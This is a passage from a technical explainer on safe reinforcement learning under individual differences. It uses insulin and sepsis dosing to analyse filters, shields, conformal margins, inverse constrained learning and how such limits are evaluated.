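Three training runs per combination are also too few to show how often a run goes badly. With the predictive filter, RCPO's rate of low blood sugar in type 2 diabetes with a pump averaged 10% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so at least one run must have been far worse than the others. CRPO's time in range with the filter in patients without a pump has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests the figure may come from a single run.

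A separate test pooled all three settings and gave smaller gains, 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lag, although it used the best of four penalty sizes for each algorithm. It is unclear why the gains were smaller. In the same test, the filter still helped when simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, with gains of 3.6 points for CPO and 5.0 for PPO-Lag.

### A guarantee that depends on the forecast

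Kwon and colleagues also prove a theorem about low glucose. Let $g_\tau$ be the patient's real glucose at time $\tau$ and $\hat{g}_\tau$ the forecast. Suppose that for any action at time $t$, over a forecast of length $H$,

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{t \le \tau \le t+H} \big(\hat{g}_\tau - g_\tau\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The probability that the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high is at least $1-\alpha$. If the filter permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$, then real glucose stays at or above 70 for that period with at least the same probability. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 10, the forecast must stay at or above 80, so real glucose cannot be below 70 unless the forecast is more than 10 too high.

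The theorem covers one decision at a time and only the actions the filter checked. It also assumes that the filter rules out unsafe actions, but the version in the experiments only makes them less likely.

The condition on the forecast is harder to meet. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on days held back from training. On unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1, and it was above 10 mg/dL in five of the nine combinations of age group and setting.

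An average error does not give $\alpha$ directly, because it includes forecasts that are too low, which do no harm here. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average of 8.1 means that the forecast is more than 10 too high about 16% of the time. For the children with type 1, this happens about 40% of the time. Reducing these rates to 5% would require a margin of about 17 for those adults and 62 for the children, which would raise the children's threshold from 80 to 132. These figures apply to any single moment, and keeping the error within the margin over the whole forecast is harder.

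A forecast can also be too short to show the full effect of a dose. Kwon and colleagues tested forecasts up to two hours ahead. If insulin works evenly over four hours, a dose of three units lowers the woman's glucose from 180 to 105 after two hours, which passes the check at 80, and to 30 after four. Later checks would discourage more insulin, but only food could offset the insulin already in her body.

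### How much the personal forecast contributed

An agent trained on only one patient can learn little about how patients differ, so it was likely to do somewhat worse on new patients. Kwon and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on several patients, so their results cannot show how much of the gap would remain after training on more patients.

The results also do not isolate the benefit of a personal forecast, because the two filters differ in their thresholds, in whether they can force a dose and in whether they use a forecast at all. A more direct test would run the predictive filter twice on the same patients, once with personal weights and once with average ones. Kwon and colleagues made that comparison for forecast error, which was 1% to 10% lower with personal weights. The average weights were a demanding baseline because they came from the test patients themselves. Even with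 average weights, the model uses each patient's recent readings, so its forecasts are still partly personal.

All the patients were simulated, and Kwon and colleagues caution that events such as unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. Real patients may also differ in ways that no simulator includes.

### A test on a race car and a walking robot

Roboticists often try to close this kind of gap with *domain randomisation*, which trains the agent in many simulated versions of a machine with different physical properties. This variety may not be enough. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, trained entirely in simulation under a cost budget. With domain randomisation, the policies met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines.

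Simulators are never exact, and applying the budget to the average over all the simulated versions makes this problem worse. Low costs in easy versions can offset high costs in difficult ones, and the real machine may behave like a difficult one.

The SPiDR method adds an extra cost wherever the simulated versions disagree. At each step, several versions predict the next state from the same state $s$ and action $a$. The cost becomes

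$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + w\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predictions, added up over the components of the state, and $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses. For example, if simulated cars with different tyres all end up in nearly the same place after a gentle turn, the extra cost is small. If some of them skid after a fast turn, it is large, so the agent learns to slow down.

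This method met the budget on both machines. The car also did its task better than with domain randomisation, because it approached the target more slowly and was less likely to overshoot. The walking robot completed every trial without falling, compared with about 12% of trials under RAMU, another method designed for uncertain dynamics, with its default settings.

As and colleagues prove that the real machine will meet the budget if the extra cost is large enough to cover the mismatch with the simulator. But no one knows the size of the mismatch until they test the real machine. Zubia says in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* that earlier work on safe transfer had a stricter condition, which required the parts of the dynamics that matter for safety to stay the same.

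The evaluation used five trials on the car and ten on the robot. Repeated trials on one car show how consistently a policy works on that car, but give little evidence of how it would work on another car with worn tyres. The trials also tested a cost budget rather than a hard limit.

Tests across many systems are easier in simulation. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated buildings of six types and split them into training and test sets for agents that control heating and cooling. They note that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others. Their benchmark scores comfort and energy use but has no safety limit, so researchers would have to add one before using the benchmark to test it.

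### A procedure for testing a limit

The tester should first describe the people or machines that will use the system and draw the test group from them at random. None of that group's data should influence the policy, the threshold, the margin or the size of any penalty. The tester also has to define a failure in advance, such as any reading under 54 during a week of use.

Each person should then go through the same meals and sensor errors with and without the limit. A third run with a simple fixed limit shows whether a more complicated limit improves results enough to justify its complexity. Repeating the test with several separately trained policies shows how much the results depend on chance in training.

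The results should include a row for every person and the average for the worst tenth, because an overall average can hide the few people in danger. Suppose one filter leaves all 20 people low for 2% of the time, and another leaves 18 people never low and two people low for 15%. The second filter has the better overall average (1.5% against 2%), but its worst tenth averages 15%. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about bounds on expected cost. The diabetes study's tables average over patients, so they do not show whether a few people had most of the lows.

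The results should have separate columns for safe doses that the limit blocked and harmful doses that it permitted. Time with glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL measures harm to the patient, but the policy, rather than the limit, may have caused it. In simulation, a tester can find the limit's own errors by copying the patient when the limit blocks a dose, giving the copy that dose and checking whether it causes harm. The same method shows whether permitted doses were safe.

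The report should also state how often the filter intervened and describe the cases in which it failed. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) recommends this for a filter that adapts to hidden parameters. In the diabetes study, the predictive filter intervened in 17% to 34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm. It also slowed the simulations by a factor of more than 30, which matters less when decisions are five minutes apart than it would for a robot.

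### How many people to test

Suppose nine new people use the system and none of them has a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the people are a random sample, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^9$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about 28%. A clean result from nine people therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 28%. For $n$ people, the highest rate that remains plausible is

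$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| People tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If no one in the test has a failure, dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. Showing at this confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes 299 people if none has a failure, or 473 if one does.

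The sample size is the number of different people tested. Testing nine people for a hundred weeks each measures those nine precisely, but it adds no one with an unusual sensitivity. The diabetes study tested 27 bodies not seen in training, nine in each age group. The sample size is still 27, even though each body was used in three diabetes settings.

An overall rate can also hide a group at high risk. If children make up 5% of users and one child in five has a failure, the overall rate can still be 1%. To show that the rate is below 1% in children, adolescents and adults separately, a tester needs about 300 of each, or 900 in total. A simulator can easily generate that many patients, but the result applies only to the population the simulator represents.

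## Fitting the limit to the individual

A shared cap fails the same people every time they receive it, and testing can only show how many of them there are. To protect them without undertreating everyone else, a designer has to set a separate limit for each person, which requires learning how that person responds.

### One floor, different dose limits

The outcome threshold can stay the same for everyone while the dose limit differs. Without active insulin, which the examples below leave out, the earlier formula for the largest safe dose becomes

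$$u_{\max} = \frac{G - 70}{S}.$$

Here $G$ is the current glucose and $S$ is the person's sensitivity. At a reading of 220, A's limit is 3 units and B's is 10, so B can have a full correction without exposing A to an overdose.

In practice the agent has only an estimate of sensitivity, $\hat{S}$. If it gives the full limit, the person's glucose ends at

$$G - (G - 70)\,\frac{S}{\hat{S}}.$$

The table shows what this means for A, whose true sensitivity is 50.

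| Basis for A's limit at 220 mg/dL | Limit (units) | Glucose after the full limit |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity, 50 | 3 | 70 |
| Estimate that is too low, 40 | 3.75 | About 33 |
| Upper bound, 60 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Fixed cap | 3 | 70 |

An estimate only 20% too low puts A in serious danger, while the fixed cap of 3 would have held A at 70. A personal limit can therefore be worse than a shared one. An estimate that is too high only makes A's correction incomplete, so the designer should divide by the highest sensitivity consistent with the evidence. If A's sensitivity could be anywhere from 40 to 60, dividing by 60 keeps glucose at 70 or above across that range.

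### How accurate the estimate has to be

Suppose the ratio of true to estimated sensitivity is log-normal with a median of 1, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of its logarithm. With personal limits, the final glucose depends only on this ratio, so the results have the same spread as they would under one shared cap in a population whose log sensitivities had a standard deviation of $\tau$.

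Replacing $\sigma$ with $\tau$ in the earlier formula gives the largest share of people that personal limits can suit. At a reading of 220, the best shared cap suits 24% of people when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Personal limits suit 56% if $\tau$ is 0.2, which puts 95% of estimates within a factor of about 1.5 of the truth, and 95% if $\tau$ is 0.08. When the errors are as wide as the differences between people ($\tau = \sigma$), personal limits are no better than a shared cap.

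### Scaling by a known trait

The method that needs the least data calculates the limit from a trait already on record, such as body weight. It works from the first dose because it doesn't need to observe any response, but it assumes that people with the same trait respond alike.

Suppose a clinic doesn't know how much insulin a woman takes each day and assumes half a unit per kilogram. She weighs 68 kg, so the estimate is 34 units. The common rule of dividing 1,700 by daily units then gives a sensitivity of 50 and a limit of 3 units at a glucose of 220. If she actually takes 27 units a day, the same rule gives a sensitivity of 63, and 3 units would lower her glucose to about 31.

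A trait has to predict sensitivity very well before scaling helps much. If its correlation with the logarithm of sensitivity is $\rho$, and both follow bell curves, the spread that remains is

$$\tau = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.6 reduces the spread only from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the share of people the limit suits from 24% to 30%. A correlation of 0.9 raises that share only to 52%. Scaling is therefore better for choosing a starting limit than for setting the final one.

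### Raising the limit in small steps

Another method starts each new patient on a limit low enough for the most sensitive patient and raises it as the new patient's responses come in. It assumes that a patient's response to a small dose predicts the response to a larger one.

Suppose A starts with the limit for a sensitivity of 100, which is 1.5 units at 220. The sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL at each reading. After 1.5 units, A's reading falls by 75, but the true fall could be from 55 to 95. A's sensitivity is therefore between 37 and 63, and the next limit at 220 is $150/63$, or about 2.4 units. If a dose of 2.4 then lowers the reading by 120, the upper bound on sensitivity drops to 58 and the limit rises to about 2.6.

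Smaller first steps would be safer but would reveal less. Half a unit would lower A's glucose by 25, and with the same sensor error, A's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10 to 90.

One response is weak evidence for raising a limit, because the calculation also assumes that nothing else changed A's glucose. If a snack raised it by 30 during the first test, the reading would fall by only 45. The upper bound on sensitivity would then be 43 and the new limit 3.46 units, and a dose at that limit would lower A's glucose to 47.

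### A statistical test before each change

An early method, published in 2017, uses a statistical test to decide when one patient's data justify a change. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* calls algorithms of this kind *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of harm, $g$, and the largest acceptable probability of causing it, $\delta$. If the algorithm $a$ turns the data $D$ into a policy $a(D)$, it must satisfy

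$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In the diabetes example, the policy chooses the insulin dose before each meal. The measure $g$ is the expected amount of low glucose under the new policy minus the expected amount under the current one, so any increase counts as harm. The algorithm estimates what a new policy would do from days recorded while the patient follows an initial treatment policy. The patient stays on the current treatment unless the test shows with enough confidence that low glucose will not increase. As a further safeguard, a clinician can set the range of doses the algorithm may consider.

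Suppose the algorithm estimates that a new policy would prevent three low readings a day, with a standard error of 2. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is an increase of 0.3 readings, so the algorithm keeps the current policy. Four times as many days of data would halve the standard error, and the bound would become a decrease of 1.4 readings, which would let the new policy pass.

In 200 simulated trials, a standard algorithm always changed the treatment and often made low glucose more common, even though its reward penalised low glucose. A Seldonian algorithm never made low glucose more common, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. Having no failures in 200 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

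Because the test uses one patient's data, other patients' good results cannot hide harm to that person. However, it only compares the new policy with the old one, so if the initial treatment causes frequent lows, a policy that causes equally many can pass. The test also averages over days, so a policy that causes an occasional severe low could still pass.

### Mixing a cautious policy with a better one

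A system can also adjust a whole policy in steps. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) first train in simulation on many versions of a task. This training produces one cautious policy that is safe in every version and a set of candidate policies that each do well in a particular version.

With a new version, the agent starts with the cautious policy. It then selects the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the two policies. The chance of following the candidate starts at zero and rises as long as the measured rewards and costs agree with the predictions. If they differ too much, the agent discards the candidate and returns to the cautious policy before trying another.

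The first increase is small enough to keep the expected cost within budget even if the candidate is as bad as possible. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture used during adaptation meets the budget. The proof assumes that the new version comes from the same distribution as the training versions, and that some policy is safe in all of them with a margin. Halving this margin at least quadruples the data the guarantee requires.

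Such a policy may not exist for insulin if safety includes avoiding high glucose. The earlier worst-case cap of 1.5 units, for example, left B's glucose at 197.5. A policy that spreads doses over several hours might still suit everyone.

The guarantee also covers only the expected cost, so the agent could stay within budget while following a harmful candidate on a few days.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method on a small grid where the agent's moves sometimes went in a random direction. The shortest route passed close to forbidden squares, and the agent didn't know how often its moves would go wrong. On ten new versions, their method and three others all met the cost limit while learning. Their method lost about half as much reward during learning as the best of the others. All four started from the same cautious policy, which was easy to find because any policy that was safe with the most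 erratic movement was also safe with less erratic movement. Insulin is similar with respect to low blood sugar, since a dose that is safe for the most sensitive person is safe for everyone else.

### Estimating hidden parameters during use

Estimating the response during use needs the most data. The designer needs records from many people or machines to learn how responses can differ, and the agent then needs continuous readings from each new person or machine. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) applies this approach to simulated robots whose friction, mass and other physical properties change from one episode to the next. The agent cannot observe these properties, so it infers their combined effect from how the robot moves.

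Before the robot starts work, a model called a *function encoder* learns basis functions from 1,000 recorded episodes with different physical properties. It forecasts with a weighted sum of these functions and fits the weights to the robot's recent movements, as the diabetes study's predictive filter weights its glucose curves to fit recent data. For instance, if one function described driving on dry ground and another described driving on ice, a wet floor might have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The policy also receives the weights as input, so it can drive differently on a slippery floor without retraining.

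A preliminary check lets the policy act freely at most steps. When that check fails, the shield takes over:

1. It samples several possible actions from the policy.
2. It predicts the next state for each one.
3. It scores each action by the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the required distance and a margin for prediction error.
4. It chooses at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest.

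The researchers also changed the training objective by adding a term between −1 and 0 to the value of each action. This term is close to −1 when the policy favours actions with a high expected cost, which encourages the policy to propose fewer actions that the shield would have to replace.

### Conformal prediction

The margin for prediction error comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose a glucose model has made 19 forecasts for one person, and its largest overestimate was 14 mg/dL. If the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The next forecast is therefore at most 14 mg/dL too high with 95% probability, and requiring a forecast of at least 84 mg/dL keeps glucose at 70 or above with the same probability.

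In general, after $t$ past errors, the margin $\Gamma$ is the $q$-th smallest, where

$$q = \lceil (t+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the next error exceeds the margin. The method works with any prediction model and doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. A poor model gets a wider margin, which rules out more actions. With $\delta$ at 2%, as in the robot experiments, the method cannot provide a margin until there are 49 past errors, because $q$ is larger than $t$ before then.

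The reasoning also requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent usually breaks this assumption because its actions lead it into new situations. For example, a glucose model that was accurate overnight may be much less accurate after breakfast.

The shield therefore uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after an error exceeds it and narrows it otherwise. This can keep the long-run share of errors that exceed the margin near $\delta$, but several may still occur in a row just after conditions change.

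For the first 100 steps of each episode, when the shield has the least information about the robot, it collects errors without applying the margin. An insulin agent that made a decision every five minutes would spend more than eight hours in this phase. A person's insulin sensitivity can change between morning and evening, so the estimate might be out of date soon after the shield starts applying the margin.

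### What the shield guarantees

The predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may each be wrong by up to $\Gamma$, so the shield adds $2\Gamma$ to the required distance. If the robot must stay 0.5 metres away and $\Gamma$ is 0.1 metres, the predicted distance must be more than 0.7 metres.

The main theorem bounds the long-run share of steps with a safety violation:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta).$$

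Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the long-run share of steps at which no available action passes the check. If at least one action passes at every step, the bound is $\delta$, which is 2% in the experiments. If no action passes at 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%. The designer cannot know $\bar{\epsilon}$ in advance. For glucose readings taken every five minutes, even a 2% rate allows almost half an hour of violations a day.

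The proof makes several assumptions:

- The hidden properties stay constant during an episode.
- The conformal margin covers the prediction error with the stated probability.
- The state shows where the obstacles are.
- The shield samples enough actions to find a safe one if it exists.

The check also covers only the next step. A fast car may be safe at that step but already too close to a wall to stop. Almost any insulin dose would pass a check based on a five-minute forecast, so a shield for an insulin pump would have to forecast several hours ahead.

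### Results on unseen parameters

The researchers tested the shield on two simulated robots, each with four tasks such as reaching a target or pushing an object. During training, they multiplied properties such as gravity and friction by factors from 0.25 to 1.75. The tests used more extreme factors, up to 2.5, and most had extra obstacles. They trained each method three times and tested every policy on 100 episodes.

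The comparison algorithms received the true values of the hidden properties, while the shield had to infer their effects. Even so, in the plotted results, the shield combined with the new training objective achieved the best or nearly the best balance of reward and safety on every task. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag earned high rewards but had more violations, and constrained policy optimisation was safer but often earned little reward. The shield took over at 6% to 23% of steps and added at most about 14% to the running time.

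The separate results from the end of training are less consistent. The table gives the share of steps with a violation. The shield's range covers four versions that sampled 5, 10, 20 or 50 possible actions.

| Algorithm and task | Algorithm alone | With shield and new objective |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, point robot, circling | 13.4% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| PPO-Lag, car, reaching a target | 3.4% | 3.4% to 3.8% |
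| RCPO, point robot, pressing a button | 1.7% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| RCPO, car, circling | 1.6% | 1.3% to 1.9% |

The shield helped most where the original algorithm was least safe. In the car's target task, all four versions had slightly more violations than PPO-Lag alone. Sampling more actions did not reliably help, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the sampling and to prediction errors that make the safety scores misleading. Some rates were above 2%, possibly because no action passed at some steps or because the margin was not yet in use at the start of an episode.

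Giving the other algorithms the true values of the hidden properties was not enough to keep them safe. The researchers compared six of these algorithms in a world where the properties stayed constant and in one where they changed between episodes. With the point robot, the total cost rose from 18.0 in the constant world to 38.4 in the changing one. An accurate estimate of insulin sensitivity would likewise help only if the agent had also learned how to use it.

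All these tests were simulated. The researchers warn that users may trust the guarantee too much when the recorded data do not cover extreme conditions.

### Learning to adapt safely

*Meta-learning*, which Ni and Kamgarpour's method uses, trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with little experience. An agent trained on many simulated patients could adjust quickly to a new patient, but the patient can still come to harm while the agent is adjusting.

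*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) claims the first provable guarantees for this setting. It bounds the average violation across tasks, and the bound is tighter when the tasks are similar. If each task were a patient, the average could still hide serious harm to someone whose response was unusual.

Some newer methods, called in-context reinforcement learning, adapt without changing the agent's parameters. The agent receives its own history as input and uses it to choose its next action. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both aim for agents that improve on new tasks while staying within a user-specified cost budget.

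In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) have the stricter aim of keeping every state safe with high probability. Their method determines which actions are permitted from both the current state and what the agent believes about the task.

Suppose a new patient with a reading of 220 is equally likely to have A's sensitivity or B's. A dose of 4 units is safe only for B, so it has a 50% chance of being safe. The agent could instead give one unit and measure the fall in glucose. If that fall is nine times as likely for B as for A, the probability that the patient responds like B rises to 90%. A filter that requires a 99% chance of safety would still block the 4-unit dose, but it could allow the dose after more evidence that the patient responds like B.

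In the full method, one neural network summarises the agent's experience of the task, and another estimates the probability that an action will keep the system safe from then on. If this probability is too low, the filter replaces the action with one from a second policy trained only for safety.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one experiment, the robot had to match an unknown target speed, which was sometimes above the limit. Across 30 test tasks, the method had almost no violations. A standard meta-learning method had many, and adding a Lagrange multiplier reduced them but did not bring them close to zero. Each result comes from three training runs. Li and colleagues left out earlier safe meta-learning methods because they could not get them to perform well enough with the same amount of experience.

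These results are weak evidence about differences between individuals, such as insulin sensitivity. The tasks had different goals, but the robot's body and speed limit were the same in all of them, so the agent could stay safe without working out which task it had. With insulin, the safe dose depends on the patient's sensitivity, which is hidden from the agent. A closer test would give the robot a different body in each task and count safety violations from the first step.

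## Learning the limit from expert decisions

To fit a limit to a person, a designer needs either a trait that predicts their response or observations of that response. A hospital may have neither for a new patient, but it may have thousands of records of doctors adjusting doses for individual patients. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover a limit from such records. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define the task as inferring from demonstrations of experts' behaviour the implicit constraints they follow.

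### Inferring what experts avoid

Suppose doctors choose among 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of insulin for the woman at 180 mg/dL. A designer who cares only about fast glucose reduction gives an agent one point of reward per unit of insulin. That agent would usually choose 3 units, which would lower her glucose to 30 mg/dL. If the doctors never choose 3 units, they probably have a reason that the reward leaves out, and the method represents that reason as a limit.

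The calculation needs a model of how experts choose. In the usual one, an action becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises, unless the limit forbids it. For a single decision,

$$p(a \mid \phi) = \frac{\phi(a)\,e^{r(a)}}{\sum_b \phi(b)\,e^{r(b)}}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, and $\phi(a)$ is 1 if the limit permits the action and 0 if it doesn't. The product of these probabilities over all the records is the *likelihood*, and the method searches for the limit that maximizes it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version for whole sequences of decisions, in which a neural network outputs $\phi$ as a number between 0 and 1.

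If every dose is permitted, the model assigns a 64% chance to a 3-unit dose each time. The chance of 20 records with no 3-unit dose would then be about one in a billion. Forbidding 3 units makes the same records nearly a billion times more likely. If the 20 records contained no zero doses, that would be only weak evidence that zero doses are forbidden, because the model assigns them just a 3% chance each time.

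Real treatment involves too many possible sequences to add up, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current limit.
2. It compares the agent's actions with the experts'. It raises the cost of actions that the agent takes more often than the experts do, and lowers the cost of actions that the experts take more often.

In the first round, the agent usually gives 3 units and the doctors never do, so the penalty for 3 units rises. In the next round, the agent gives 2 units about two-thirds of the time. If the doctors do the same, the limit has settled. If they rarely give 2 units, the penalty for 2 units rises too.

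All this assumes the designer already knows the right reward, and any mistake in the reward carries over into the limit. For example, doctors may give smaller doses at night because there are fewer nurses to check patients. If the reward ignores staffing, the method will treat ordinary doses as dangerous at night.

### Different limits can fit the same records

If every record shows the woman's glucose at 180 mg/dL and no dose above 2 units, the doctors may be capping the dose at 2 units. They may equally be keeping her glucose at 80 or above, since 2 units lower it from 180 to 80. The two rules allow different maximum doses at other glucose readings, and for the man whose glucose falls by 100 mg/dL per unit.

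| Patient | Largest dose with a cap of 2 units | Glucose afterwards (mg/dL) | Largest dose with a floor of 80 | Glucose afterwards (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at 180 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Woman at 280 | 2 | 180 | 4 | 80 |
| Man at 230 | 2 | 30 | 1.5 | 80 |

Records at other glucose levels, or from people with other sensitivities, would help to choose between the rules, but more records of the woman at 180 would not. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines a set of feasible constraints and proposes two ways of exploring an environment to infer constraints from less data. A simulator allows such exploration, but a hospital must rely on records of patients its doctors have already treated.

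Another response is to keep several candidate rules and give each a probability. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this. A cautious designer could then permit only the doses that every plausible rule allows, which would be 2 units for the woman at 280 and 1.5 for the man at 230. The man would be safe, but the woman would stay at 180 even though a larger dose might have been fine.

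Their benchmark also provides a way to check an inferred limit. They chose the constraints and trained simulated experts to obey them, so they could compare the inferred limit with the true one. Limits inferred from doctors' decisions can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the exact limits doctors use.

A simpler alternative to inferring a limit is to correct the reward until the agent behaves like the experts. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) compared the two approaches and found that inferred constraints carry over to new environments more safely. This may be because a limit still applies when the rewards change. In the insulin example, subtracting 2 points from the reward for 3 units makes 2 units the better choice, but if a new setting adds 5 points for 3 units, the agent will go back to that dose unless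 a limit forbids it.

### The Constraint Transformer and sepsis

Most algorithms of this kind let an agent act in an environment to find out what it would do without the limit, and they judge each decision from the current state alone. Both are problems in a hospital, where the agent has only past records and the effect of a dose can depend on earlier ones. The Constraint Transformer, a method from 2024, addresses both. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to consider earlier measurements and treatments when it assigns a cost. A separate model of how patients respond generates the unsafe treatment sequences that the records lack.

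Its developers tested it on sepsis treatment, where the agent chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They object to clipping doses at a fixed maximum because patients differ in how much they can tolerate. The objection is sound in principle, as the insulin calculations showed, but their experiment supports it less well than it first appears to.

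For comparison, they defined a fixed cost that applied whenever the agent gave more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours or more than 1 microgram of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute. The policy trained with this cost almost stopped giving vasopressor. That would be a serious failure, because some patients with sepsis die without the drug.

The threshold alone can't explain it, because ordinary vasopressor doses are around 0.1 to 0.2, and clipping at 1 would not have changed them.

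The way the agent was trained may explain this. An algorithm that adds up cost over a whole episode can penalize a small dose for the larger doses that tend to follow it. Patients who receive 0.2 now are more likely than others to need more than 1 later, so the algorithm may learn to avoid starting the drug. One way to test this directly would be to train the same agent without the cost and clip its doses at 1. If it then gave ordinary doses, the problem would be how the cost entered training rather than the fixed threshold.

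With the learned cost, the policy's highest vasopressor dose was 0.11, while doctors gave more than 0.75 in 2.27% of cases. The developers count fewer high doses as an improvement in safety, and some of the doctors' high doses may well have been excessive. But a patient in severe shock who needed 0.75 would get at most about a seventh of it. The policy's maximum was also below 0.15, an ordinary dose, so the complaint about the fixed cost applies to the learned one too.

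We also can't tell from a maximum of 0.11 whether the limits were individual, because a flat cap of 0.11 for everyone would produce the same maximum. To establish that they were, researchers would have to show that the permitted dose varied between patients and that patients with higher limits tolerated higher doses. It would also be useful to compare the learned cost with a flat cap that allowed the same average dose.

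### A survival score that rewards small doses

The developers also report that their policy came closer to treatment with low mortality. To measure this, they ranked patients by how far the doctors' doses were from the policy's recommendations, then calculated the survival rate among the closest matches. The policy scores well if patients who happened to receive roughly what it recommends tended to survive.

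Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis. Eighty are mildly ill and receive no vasopressor, and four of them die. Twenty are severely ill and receive a dose of 0.5, and eight of them die. A policy that never gives the drug most closely matches the 80 mildly ill patients, so it scores 95%, their survival rate. A policy that copied the doctors exactly would match all 100 patients and score 88%. Withholding the drug therefore scores higher, even though the sickest patients may need it, and any policy that keeps doses very low gets the same advantage.

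Earlier sepsis research relied on similar evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and took low mortality where the gap was near zero as a sign that the policy might be valid. A year later, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* criticised such plots, using a random policy and a no-treatment policy for comparison.

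Two other results for the Constraint Transformer were unfavourable. One was the error in its vasopressor doses, measured against the doses doctors gave. A dose that differs from the doctors' is not always wrong, but this method infers its limits from their decisions, so a large difference needs explaining.

The other was its *doubly robust estimate*. This combines a model's prediction of how patients would do under the new policy with a correction from the real records. The correction gives more weight to histories in which the doctors did what the policy recommends:

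$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weight $w$ is a product of ratios, one for each decision $t$. If a deterministic policy would have chosen differently from the doctors even once, its weight for that patient is zero. A typical sepsis history has about 13 decisions. If a policy agreed with the doctors half the time, independently at each decision, it would match all 13 decisions for one patient in 8,192. In a database of 19,275 patients, only two or three would count towards the policy's evaluation.

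The poor estimate is therefore weak evidence against the Constraint Transformer. The 2018 evaluation work tried a weighted version of the doubly robust method on a learned policy, the doctors' policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. The typical estimates were close together and most varied widely, so it was hard to tell which policy was best. The prediction model was also far too optimistic, and its estimates implied that nobody would die. But the survival ranking is no more reliable, so there is no good reason to believe that favourable result and disregard the doubly robust estimate.

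### Rare because dangerous, or rarely needed

In the example of 100 patients, 40% of those who received vasopressor died, compared with 5% of the others. An algorithm without data on how ill the patients were would estimate that the drug greatly increases the risk of death. Yet if 14 of the 20 severely ill patients would have died without it, the drug saved six lives. This error is due to *confounding*. The severity of the illness affects both the treatment and the outcome, so the drug appears to cause deaths that the illness caused.

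Confounding can distort an inferred limit even when the method doesn't use data on which patients died. Doctors rarely give vasopressor doses above 0.75, so an algorithm that infers limits from what experts avoid may treat such doses as nearly forbidden, though they may be rare only because few patients need them. With an accurate reward, the algorithm could distinguish forbidden doses from rarely needed ones. If most patients gained nothing from a high dose, the reward would already explain why doctors seldom give it, just as it explained the missing zero doses of insulin. A reward that depends mainly on eventual survival may not reflect how little most patients gain from a high dose.

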